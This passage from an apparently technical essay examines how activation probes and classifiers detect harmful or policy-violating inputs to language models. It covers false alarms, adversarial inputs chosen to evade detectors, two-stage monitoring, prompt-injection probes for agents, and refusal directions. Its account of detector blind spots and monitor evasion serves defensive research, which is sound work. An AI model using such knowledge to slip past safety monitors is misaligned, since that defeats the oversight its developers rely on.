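The probes gave the harmful request in a pair a higher score than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a detector has to apply one threshold to every topic, and a harmless request about malware can score higher than a harmful request about something else. Even with a new threshold chosen from the pairs themselves, the average error was 23% to 33%, counting misses and false alarms equally.

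Schwarz also tried other ways of training the probes.

| Training method | Harmful requests caught | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Main probes, five models | 94% to 100% | 69% to 99% |
| Other types of probe, same labels, five models | 20% to 67% | 0% to 21% |
| Statistical methods using about 4,000 labels from 43 categories, three models | 87% to 97% | 13% to 26% |

The last row is the best compromise, but the method changed along with the labels, so the improvement may not all come from more varied examples. Even in that row, the false alarm rate on the twins was over a hundred times the 0.1% target. Such twins are far rarer in real traffic, but they could make up much of the traffic from security researchers.

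Training directly on the pairs worked much better. With about 112 labels from 56 pairs, probes on three models had an average error of 4% to 11% on the remaining pairs. A few labels near the policy's boundary can evidently improve accuracy more than many labels far from it. However, a classifier that only counted words had an error of 12% after training on the pairs, so the two kinds of request probably differed in wording as well as purpose.

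These results show that XSTest is a weak test of whether a detector will allow legitimate work on dangerous topics. The guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) has a false-alarm rate of 4.8% on XSTest, but Schwarz's probes had a lower rate and still blocked most of the twins. Some developers now train on large numbers of such pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) used a pool of 155,769 harmless twins, which keep a harmful request's topic and much of its vocabulary but change its purpose.

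### Inputs chosen to be missed

A detection rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't apply to people trying to get past the detector. If the detector misses one kind of disguise that appears in one message in a million, the measured rate barely changes, but someone who discovers that disguise can use it every time.

Even a large number of labels for ordinary violations may therefore do little to catch deliberate evasion. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector that compares each prompt's activations with those of 1,600 labelled examples. On Llama 3, it caught 0.2% of one kind of attack. Replacing 200 of the harmful examples with other ordinary harmful requests made no difference, but replacing the same 200 with examples structured like the attack raised detection to 100%.

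Adding the new examples lowered average detection of the other eleven kinds of attack from 79% to 73% on Llama 3 and from 47% to 10% on Mistral, where detection of the targeted attack also fell. A developer who adds labels for each new attack therefore has to retest the detector on the old ones. All of these attacks were already public, and none had been designed to defeat this detector, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

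Random samples can't measure this risk, so developers pay people to look for gaps. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built, and they found one serious vulnerability. These figures give a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes, but not a detection rate, because the next attacker may try something none of the testers thought of.

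### Passing suspicious inputs to a better classifier

A common answer to these difficulties is to have a low-compute probe pass anything suspicious to a better classifier, which makes the final decision. The probe's false alarms then use extra computation instead of blocking users. In Anthropic's system, the second stage cleared roughly 109 of every 110 exchanges that the probe passed on.

This makes the probe easier to build. The forum's hypothetical detector from earlier caught 20% of restricted posts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but 90% at 5%. A probe that has learned the policy line only roughly could be good enough at the looser threshold. The moderators could also check that threshold with far fewer posts, since 60 permitted posts without an alarm are enough to show a rate below 5%.

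The second classifier's task also becomes easier. Suppose a million inputs include 100 restricted ones, and the probe sends 55,000 inputs to the classifier, including nearly all of those 100. About one in 550 of the inputs the classifier receives is restricted, compared with one in 10,000 originally. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.1%, the classifier can wrongly flag 1,000 of the 55,000, or 1.8%. By the rule of three, testing it on 165 permitted inputs is enough to show this if it flags none of them. But those 165 must be inputs that the probe sent on, and finding them takes about 3,000 ordinary inputs. The two-stage design therefore saves computation, but verifying the final false-alarm rate takes as much traffic as it would with a single stage.

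The second classifier still can't catch what the probe misses, because it never receives those inputs. If the probe catches 90% of restricted inputs and the classifier catches 90% of what it receives, the system catches only 81%. A looser threshold doesn't always prevent the probe's misses. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the probes still missed between 29% and 60% of attacks at the 5% target. For an earlier two-stage system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

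A loose threshold can also flag so many harmless inputs that the savings shrink. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that screen the emails, files and web pages an AI agent reads for instructions planted by an attacker. At the default threshold, the usual kind of probe flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", the same moments in the same tasks without the planted text. The probe had partly learned where in a conversation attacks tend to appear.

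Kale and Vishwanath then used a different training method for the probe and added harmless examples that matched the attacks in timing or formatting. The share of clean twins flagged fell to 17%, and items needing a second check fell from 315,000 to 74,000 per million, which would save about 67 hours at one second per check. Most of the improvement came from the added examples. With the training method and layer held fixed, adding roughly 500 harmless look-alikes and 120 distinct clean twins to about 20,000 labelled moments reduced the share of twins flagged from 57% to 16%.

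These extra labels mattered less with a strict threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal content in an application the probes hadn't trained on, the usual probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the new one caught 74%. Such a threshold is already above the scores of most clean twins and can be set without examples of attacks. A developer with few labels may therefore do better to set the threshold on its own traffic before paying for more training data.

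A second stage also reduces the need for labels more on one side of the disagreement set than on the other. If the probe has mostly learned generic harm, it will flag harmful requests that the policy permits, such as questions about ransomware under Anthropic's chemical-weapons policy. A second classifier that applies the policy can clear these, so the probe doesn't need many labelled examples of them. But the probe will miss harmless-looking inputs that the policy restricts, such as cipher lessons or posts about unlimited ammunition, and no later stage will check them. Most of a small labelling budget for the probe should therefore go to examples of this second kind.

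## What learning curves show about reuse of a harm concept

If a probe trained on few labels mostly learns generic harm, it makes sense to use a small number of labels on examples that look harmless but that the policy restricts. The usual argument that such a probe mostly learns generic harm has five steps.

1. A language model already represents harm as a direction in its activations.
2. A classifier needs only a few labels to find a distinction that the model represents in this way.
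3. Harm detectors do learn from a few labels.
4. They must therefore be reusing the model's concept of harm.
5. A developer's policy line is a small adjustment of that concept, so it should also take only a few labels.

If this is right, the forum's moderators could start from the model's concept of harm and correct it with their fifty posts.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the first three. Reusing a harm concept would explain fast learning, but so would any other difference that cleanly separates the training examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes learned to detect spam from a handful of emails, and that isn't a reason to think they were detecting harm. Step 5 has a separate problem. In the invented chemical-weapons traffic from earlier, labels for generic harm matched the policy's labels on 97% of exchanges, yet a perfect harm detector missed most of the exchanges the policy restricts.

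### Harm, topic, wording or refusal

Suppose a developer with Anthropic's chemical-weapons policy trains a probe on questions about nerve agents and questions about gardening. At least four properties separate the two groups.

| Message | Harmful | About chemistry | Alarming words | Model likely to refuse | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I purify a nerve agent? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restricted |
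| How do I grow tomatoes? | No | No | No | No | Permitted |
| How does a town purify river water? | No | Yes | No | No | Permitted |
| How can I kill a Python process? | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | Permitted |
| Help me plan a school shooting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Permitted |

The first two rows fit all four properties equally well, so a probe trained on those rows could rely on any of the four. The other rows show that no single property matches the policy.

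Some evidence suggests that probes respond to more than alarming words. The question about Python comes from XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes beat a classifier given only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, and by 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model, on a set drawn from other benchmarks. These probes used base models, which have had no safety training. The result supports step 1 because it suggests that a model can represent something close to harm before anyone trains it to refuse.

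### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Harm and refusal are easy to confuse because safety-trained models refuse most openly harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's mean activations on harmless instructions from its mean activations on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it stopped them refusing harmful ones. Later researchers often assumed that the direction represented harm.

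Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) challenged that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token before the reply, which belongs to the fixed markers that follow every instruction in a chat prompt. Activations clustered by harmfulness at the end of the instruction. Just before the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse, so harmful instructions that it would accept fell among the harmless ones.

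Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless instructions and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", which a push towards refusing wouldn't do. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This second result is weaker evidence, because the refusal direction may just make words like "No" more likely.

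According to a summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harm directions may differ between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. If so, any concept that a chemical-weapons probe reuses from the model may be narrower than harm in general.

Later work also finds separate directions for harm and refusal. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between harm and refusal in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports cosines no larger than 0.10 at any layer of a multilingual model between harm and the change in activations that accompanies refusal. But models differ in what their refusals depend on. Of four models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, two fitted the harm account,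 one responded to broader moral content, and one fell in between.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested on 15 open models whether harm detectors read a shared judgment of the request or their own model's plan to refuse. The test builds the same kind of detector on two models, A and B, and uses the prompts that exactly one of them refused. If both detectors read a shared judgment, they rank these prompts in the same order. If A's detector then predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, B's detector predicts B's refusals with an AUROC of 0.3, and the two add up to 1. If each detector reads its own model's plan to refuse, the sum is higher than 1.

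The sum exceeded 1 by only 0.04 at the end of the instruction, but by 0.23 just before the reply. The larger excess is about half that of a score that directly measures how likely the model is to begin with a refusal. So a developer who moves a probe by a few tokens can change which concept it reads, even with the same labels.

### The geometry of learning from a few examples

Step 2 is true under conditions unrelated to harm. In 2022, Ben Sorscher and colleagues proposed a theory that explains learning from a few examples in terms of the geometry of the activations.

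In a simple model, the restricted examples form one cloud of points and the permitted examples form another. Both clouds have a standard deviation of s in each of D directions, and their centres are d standard deviations apart. The developer labels m examples of each kind, draws a line between the two sample means, and classifies new points by their position along it.

Each sample mean is slightly off because it averages only m points. The line between the means therefore points partly in a wrong direction, and its cosine with the true direction is about

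cos θ = 1 / √(1 + 2D / (m·d²)).

Ignoring mistakes in placing the threshold, the error rate on new points is about

error = Φ(−(d/2)·cos θ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For D = 100, this gives the following error rates.

| Distance between centres | 5 examples per class | 25 per class | 100 per class | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 38% | 28% | 21% | 16% |
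| 4 standard deviations | 14% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 6 standard deviations | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Ten labels are nearly enough in the bottom row but almost useless in the top row. Learning is also slower when the spread covers more directions. If D were 400, the 14% in the middle row would be 27%.

Neither formula shows what the distance between the clouds represents. Questions about nerve agents and gardening could be six standard deviations apart because they differ in harm, topic and vocabulary, and the learning curve would look the same whichever of these the probe used.

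### Fifteen models and three training sizes

Mishra and colleagues also measured how harm detectors improve with more labels. They trained on 100, 500 and 2,000 examples per class (200, 1,000 and 4,000 labels in total). The labels came from public safety datasets, so they describe generic harm rather than any developer's policy.

On 600 held-out prompts from the same sources, every detector that used activations had an AUROC of at least 0.998, even with the smallest training set. The learning curve is therefore flat from the start and gives no evidence about reuse. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 0.96 to 0.98, so vocabulary alone was enough to predict most of the labels.

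Mishra and colleagues then tested the detectors on 2,248 reworded requests designed to break that link. Some harmful requests used slang, misspellings or persuasive justifications. Other harmful requests and some harmless ones had jailbreak wrappers. The set also included harmless instructions with violent-sounding words, such as "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination."

Latent Guard, a detector from Zhao and colleagues, compares a prompt's activations at every layer with the mean for harmful prompts and the mean for harmless ones. This is about as close as a detector can get to reading a single ready-made harm direction. Using activations from the end of the instruction, its AUROC on the reworded set was 0.63 with 100 examples per class and 0.65 with 2,000. Performance was poor at both sizes, and going from 200 labels to 4,000 barely improved it.

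The table gives median results over the 15 models at the largest training size. "Caught" is the share of harmful prompts the detector flags when it flags harmless prompts as often as the model refuses them, typically about one in twenty.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on text embeddings | 0.794 | 32.7% |
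| Llama Guard 3, with no training on these examples | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

A text embedding is a vector that a separate, small language model computes from the prompt. The embedding classifier does not use the guarded model's activations, yet it came within 0.015 of the linear probe. The probe was clearly better on three of the 15 models and clearly worse on one. A small neural network on the activations did no better than the same kind of network on the embeddings.

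With fewer labels, the best activation detector did worse than the embedding classifier, scoring 0.77 against 0.80 at 500 examples per class. If the guarded model's harm concept reduced the number of labels a probe needed, the probe's advantage should have been largest when labels were scarce. Instead, the probe had only a slight advantage, and only after 4,000 labels.

The comparison shows that a developer could have trained a harm classifier with about as many labels without using the guarded model's activations. It doesn't show that the guarded models lack a concept of harm, because the embeddings also come from a language model, which may represent something similar.

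The probe's one clear advantage over the embedding classifier was on harmful requests with persuasive justifications, where its AUROC was typically 0.11 higher and it was ahead on all 15 models. That advantage needed the full 4,000 labels. Probes trained on 1,000 or 4,000 labels were also much better at ignoring alarming words, but with a threshold set for prompts containing such words, the largest linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. The activations therefore contain useful information about harm that the embedding classifier didn't extract, but the probes needed many labels to use it.

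### A curve that falls

Probes that used activations from just before the reply got worse with more labels. The table shows how many more harmful prompts the linear probe caught than the model's own refusals did, again at equal false-alarm rates. The last column gives the earlier disagreement statistic, which is near 0 for a shared judgment and about 0.49 on this test for a direct measure of the plan to refuse.

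| Examples per class | Gain over the model's refusals | Link to the model's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +8.2 points | 0.25 |
| 500 | +3.2 points | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | −2.5 points | 0.12 |

With 200 labels, the probe partly detected whether the model was about to refuse. Further labels marked harm, not refusal, so training on them made the probe rely less on the model's plan to refuse. The probe then did worse at detecting harm in reworded prompts, because that plan had been the more useful signal. So at this position, the concept the probe learned quickly was largely the plan to refuse.

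Some of the early gain was an artefact, because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. Of 135 replies without such phrases, another language model classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the rest were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals worded differently. A probe that detects these still tracks the model's behaviour, so it offers little protection when the model is fully willing to help.

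A model's plan to refuse could be a worse starting point than its concept of harm for fitting a developer's own policy, because the policy may not match what the model refuses. Claude refuses to help with school shootings, but Anthropic's chemical-weapons detector should ignore those requests. The forum's moderators want to block the ammunition question, which few models would refuse.

### What a rotated direction means

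Mishra and colleagues also compared each probe's weights with the class-mean direction, which runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. At the end of the instruction, the angle between the two grew from about 13 degrees (cosine 0.975) with 100 examples per class to about 71 degrees (cosine 0.32) with 2,000.

The squared cosine gives the share of the probe's squared weights that lies along the class-mean direction. That share fell from 95% with 200 labels to 10% with 4,000. The probe at first measured little more than the most obvious difference between the classes, but with more labels most of its weight was on other features of the activations.

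At the largest training size, the class-mean direction at one layer gave an AUROC of 0.741. Letting the probe rotate away from it and learn its own direction raised this to 0.806. The linear probe's advantage over Latent Guard also came partly from using a single layer, since averaging over all layers gave only 0.65.

This counts against step 5, though less than the angle suggests. If a good detector of generic harm points 71 degrees away from the class-mean direction, a detector for a specific policy is unlikely to be a slight adjustment of that direction. But a probe can rotate a long way and still measure the same concept. Suppose one feature equals harm plus message length, a second equals length alone, and harmful and harmless messages have the same average length. The class means then differ only in the first feature. The best probe subtracts the second feature from the first, which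 turns it 45 degrees from the class-mean direction and removes length, leaving only harm.

The angle also depends on how strongly training penalises large weights. On easily separated data, probes trained with many different penalty strengths fit equally well. When Mishra and colleagues chose the strongest of these penalties, the probe trained on 100 examples per class pointed almost exactly along the class-mean direction.

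A rotation in the model itself can also have little effect on a probe's performance. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, further training rotated each base model's class-mean direction for safety by 17 to 35 degrees. Probes from the base models still worked on the new versions without retraining, and their AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Under one kind of further training, 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts. An angle therefore has to be interpreted together with its effect on performance.

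### A head start for Llama Guard and a handicap for Claude

Fine-tuning a classifier is a more direct test of whether learning one harm standard helps with another. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 on about 10,500 prompts and replies labelled under six categories of harm. They then fine-tuned both this guard model and the original Llama 2 on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data from ToxicChat, which has its own definition of toxic content.

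Llama Guard needed 20% of that data to match Llama 2 trained on all of it, a fivefold saving in labels. It also did better when both were trained on the same number of new labels. The saving excludes the 10,500 labels already used to train Llama Guard, so it only benefits developers who download the finished model instead of building it themselves.

Part of Llama Guard's head start may be unrelated to harm. Before any training on ToxicChat, Llama 2 produced malformed answers instead of "safe" or "unsafe", so Inan and colleagues set its score to zero. Llama Guard had already been trained to use the answer format. It had also been trained to follow a changing list of rules. For some harmful training examples, the developers removed the relevant category from the prompt and changed the label to "safe", which taught the model not to flag everything harmful.

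*GradSafe* (2024) got similar savings in labels with a different method. It fitted a logistic regression to a few features computed from the gradients (how each prompt would change the weights in training) of a model with Llama 2's structure. With 20% of the ToxicChat training data, it performed about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it. Well-chosen features can evidently save as many labels as earlier training on another harm standard.

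However, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic got better chemical-weapons classifiers by starting from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku than from its safety-trained or helpful-only versions.

The two results would be consistent if reuse helped where the policy line and generic harm agree and hurt in the disagreement set. In a toy model of this, a policy covers 100 equally common kinds of case, and generic harm misclassifies 20 of them. A blank detector guesses on each kind until it gets one label for that kind. A detector that starts with generic harm keeps its original classification of each of those 20 kinds until it gets six labels that contradict it.

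| Random labels | Blank detector's error | Harm-based detector's error | Harm-based detector's error in the disagreement set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| 50 | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| 100 | 18% | 20% | 100% |
| 300 | 2% | 18% | 92% |
| 600 | 0.1% | 9% | 45% |
| 1,000 | Below 0.01% | 1% | 7% |

The harm-based detector performs better up to about 90 labels and worse after that. If the generic harm concept were wrong on only two kinds of case, the detector would stay ahead until about 330 labels. By this account, Llama Guard's prior training helped because its categories overlap with ToxicChat's, while Anthropic's constitution permits so many harmful topics that starting from a safety-trained model hurt performance.

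The evidence doesn't establish this account, because another explanation fits just as well. Whatever the models had learned about harm, Llama Guard's extra training in classifying text could help any later classifier, while the Claude models' extra training in chat could hinder it. The helpful-only version's poor result favours this explanation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that helpful-only training also conflicts with their definition of harm, but they didn't test that separately.

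They also tried each starting model with only one amount of data, so the experiment has no learning curve. The base model might have learned faster, or it might only have levelled off at a lower error. Hoover and colleagues' DynaGuard results slightly support a handicap, since adding generic-harm training data lowered the score on custom policies a little. But the amount of training data changed too, and neither experiment scored the disagreement set separately.

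### Control tasks

We can learn more from a curve by comparing it with the curve for a task that the model can't already represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this method for grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label.

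The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Accuracy on the real labels alone does not distinguish the two probes. The neural network probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

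Hewitt and Liang also cut the training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 and 400. For part-of-speech tagging, this widened the accuracy gap between real and random labels, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn. The reuse argument needs this comparison because learning from few labels is evidence about a model's concepts only if the same probe needs more labels to learn an arbitrary rule.

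The developer could make a random version of a content policy by flipping a coin to decide whether to restrict or permit each entry in the constitution. It might restrict gardening advice and ransomware but permit nerve agents and essay writing. If a probe learned this policy from as few labels as it needed for the real one, it would be learning quickly by recognising topics, with little help from the model's concept of harm.

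Control tasks, which use random labels, have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels was substantially lower with a randomly initialised language model than with a trained one. A good representation makes words easier to tell apart, so it helps with the control task too. A model that represents topics well would likewise make any policy defined by topic easy to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels create a task quite unlike real language, because the best way to solve it is to memorise the labels. A harm policy with random labels has the same flaw, because it lacks rules such as Anthropic's exception for "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons".

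Newer controls address part of this problem by targeting the shortcut researchers suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict success from activations taken at different positions in a model's reasoning, and could score well just by inferring the position. One control shuffles the labels among examples at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Researchers studying harm could similarly shuffle verdicts within each topic, and any lead over that control would have to come from distinctions finer than topic.

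### Counting bits instead of labels

The label savings found by comparing two learning curves can also vary greatly with the target performance chosen for the comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead summarises the whole curve in one number.

Imagine two moderators, Alice and Bob, who have the same 200 forum posts, but only Alice has the verdicts. She wants to send Bob the verdicts in as few bits as possible.

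1. She sends the first 25 verdicts at one bit each.
2. Both train the same probe on those 25, so they have identical detectors.
3. She sends the next block using the probe's predictions. A verdict to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂(p) bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident mistakes are expensive.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all 200 verdicts.

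The total is the description length. The table compares two invented policies, assuming that the probe assigns the same probability to every correct verdict in a block.

| Posts | Policy A: probability of correct verdict | Policy A: bits | Policy B: probability of correct verdict | Policy B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 0.50 | 25.0 | 0.50 | 25.0 |
| 26 to 50 | 0.70 | 12.9 | 0.50 | 25.0 |
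| 51 to 100 | 0.85 | 11.7 | 0.60 | 36.8 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.95 | 7.4 | 0.95 | 7.4 |
| All 200 | | 57.0 | | 94.2 |

The probe ends up equally good at both policies, but policy B costs 65% more bits because the probe learned it later.

This measure can show differences that accuracy does not. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's grammar experiment with a neural-network probe. On ELMo's input layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but sending the random labels took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. One layer up, accuracy was 91.9% on random labels and 97.5% on real ones, and the random labels took more than five times as many bits.

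A short description length means that the activations and the verdicts are related in a regular way, but it doesn't identify the concept behind that relation. For example, a policy of restricting everything about chemistry would probably have a very short description, even though the resulting detector would flag a chemistry teacher's harmless requests.

### An experiment on the disagreement set

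None of the studies above plots a learning curve on the inputs where a real policy and a general standard of harm disagree. Schwarz's experiment with near-identical pairs comes closest, but it used only one training set size and a general standard of harm.

A better experiment could use Anthropic's published constitution.

1. Write several hundred messages for each entry, and have people who know the policy check the labels, especially for messages near the line.
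2. Collect verdicts on every message from several guard models that haven't seen the policy. Messages on which most of them contradict the policy form the disagreement set.
3. Make 20 arbitrary policies by reassigning "restricted" and "permitted" among the entries. Each should restrict as many entries as the real policy and contradict generic harm on as many.
4. Train linear probes on 10, 50, 200, 1,000 and 4,000 labels for every policy, with several random draws at each size. Train text-embedding and word-count classifiers on the same examples.
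5. Report error and description length separately for harmful messages that the policy permits, harmless messages that it restricts, and messages on which the policy and generic harm agree.

Unless step 3 matches the number of contradictions, an arbitrary policy could be harder to learn simply because it departs further from generic harm.

The early part of the curve would be the most informative, because a detector performing at chance is wrong on about half of the disagreement set, while one that applies a generic concept of harm is wrong on nearly all of it.

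| What the probe reads | Disagreement set after a few labels | Disagreement set as labels increase |
|---|---|---|
| Generic harm | Error well above 50% for real and arbitrary policies | Error falls slowly for both |
| The topic of each message | Error near 50% for both | Error falls equally fast for both |
| A distinction close to the real policy | Error below 50% for the real policy only | Error falls faster for the real policy |

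The text classifiers would show whether the guarded model's activations contribute anything. If an embedding classifier produced the same curves, the developer could explain them without assuming that the guarded model has its own harm concept. The developer could separate the two explanations for Llama Guard's initial advantage and Claude's disadvantage by repeating the experiment with classifiers fine-tuned from a base model, a guard model, a chat model and a model trained to classify something unrelated to harm.

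Four hundred test messages on each side of the disagreement set would give each error rate a margin of at most about five percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 50% from 90%. Checking the labels would take the most work, because a message the generator mislabeled would look exactly like a disagreement between the policy and generic harm.
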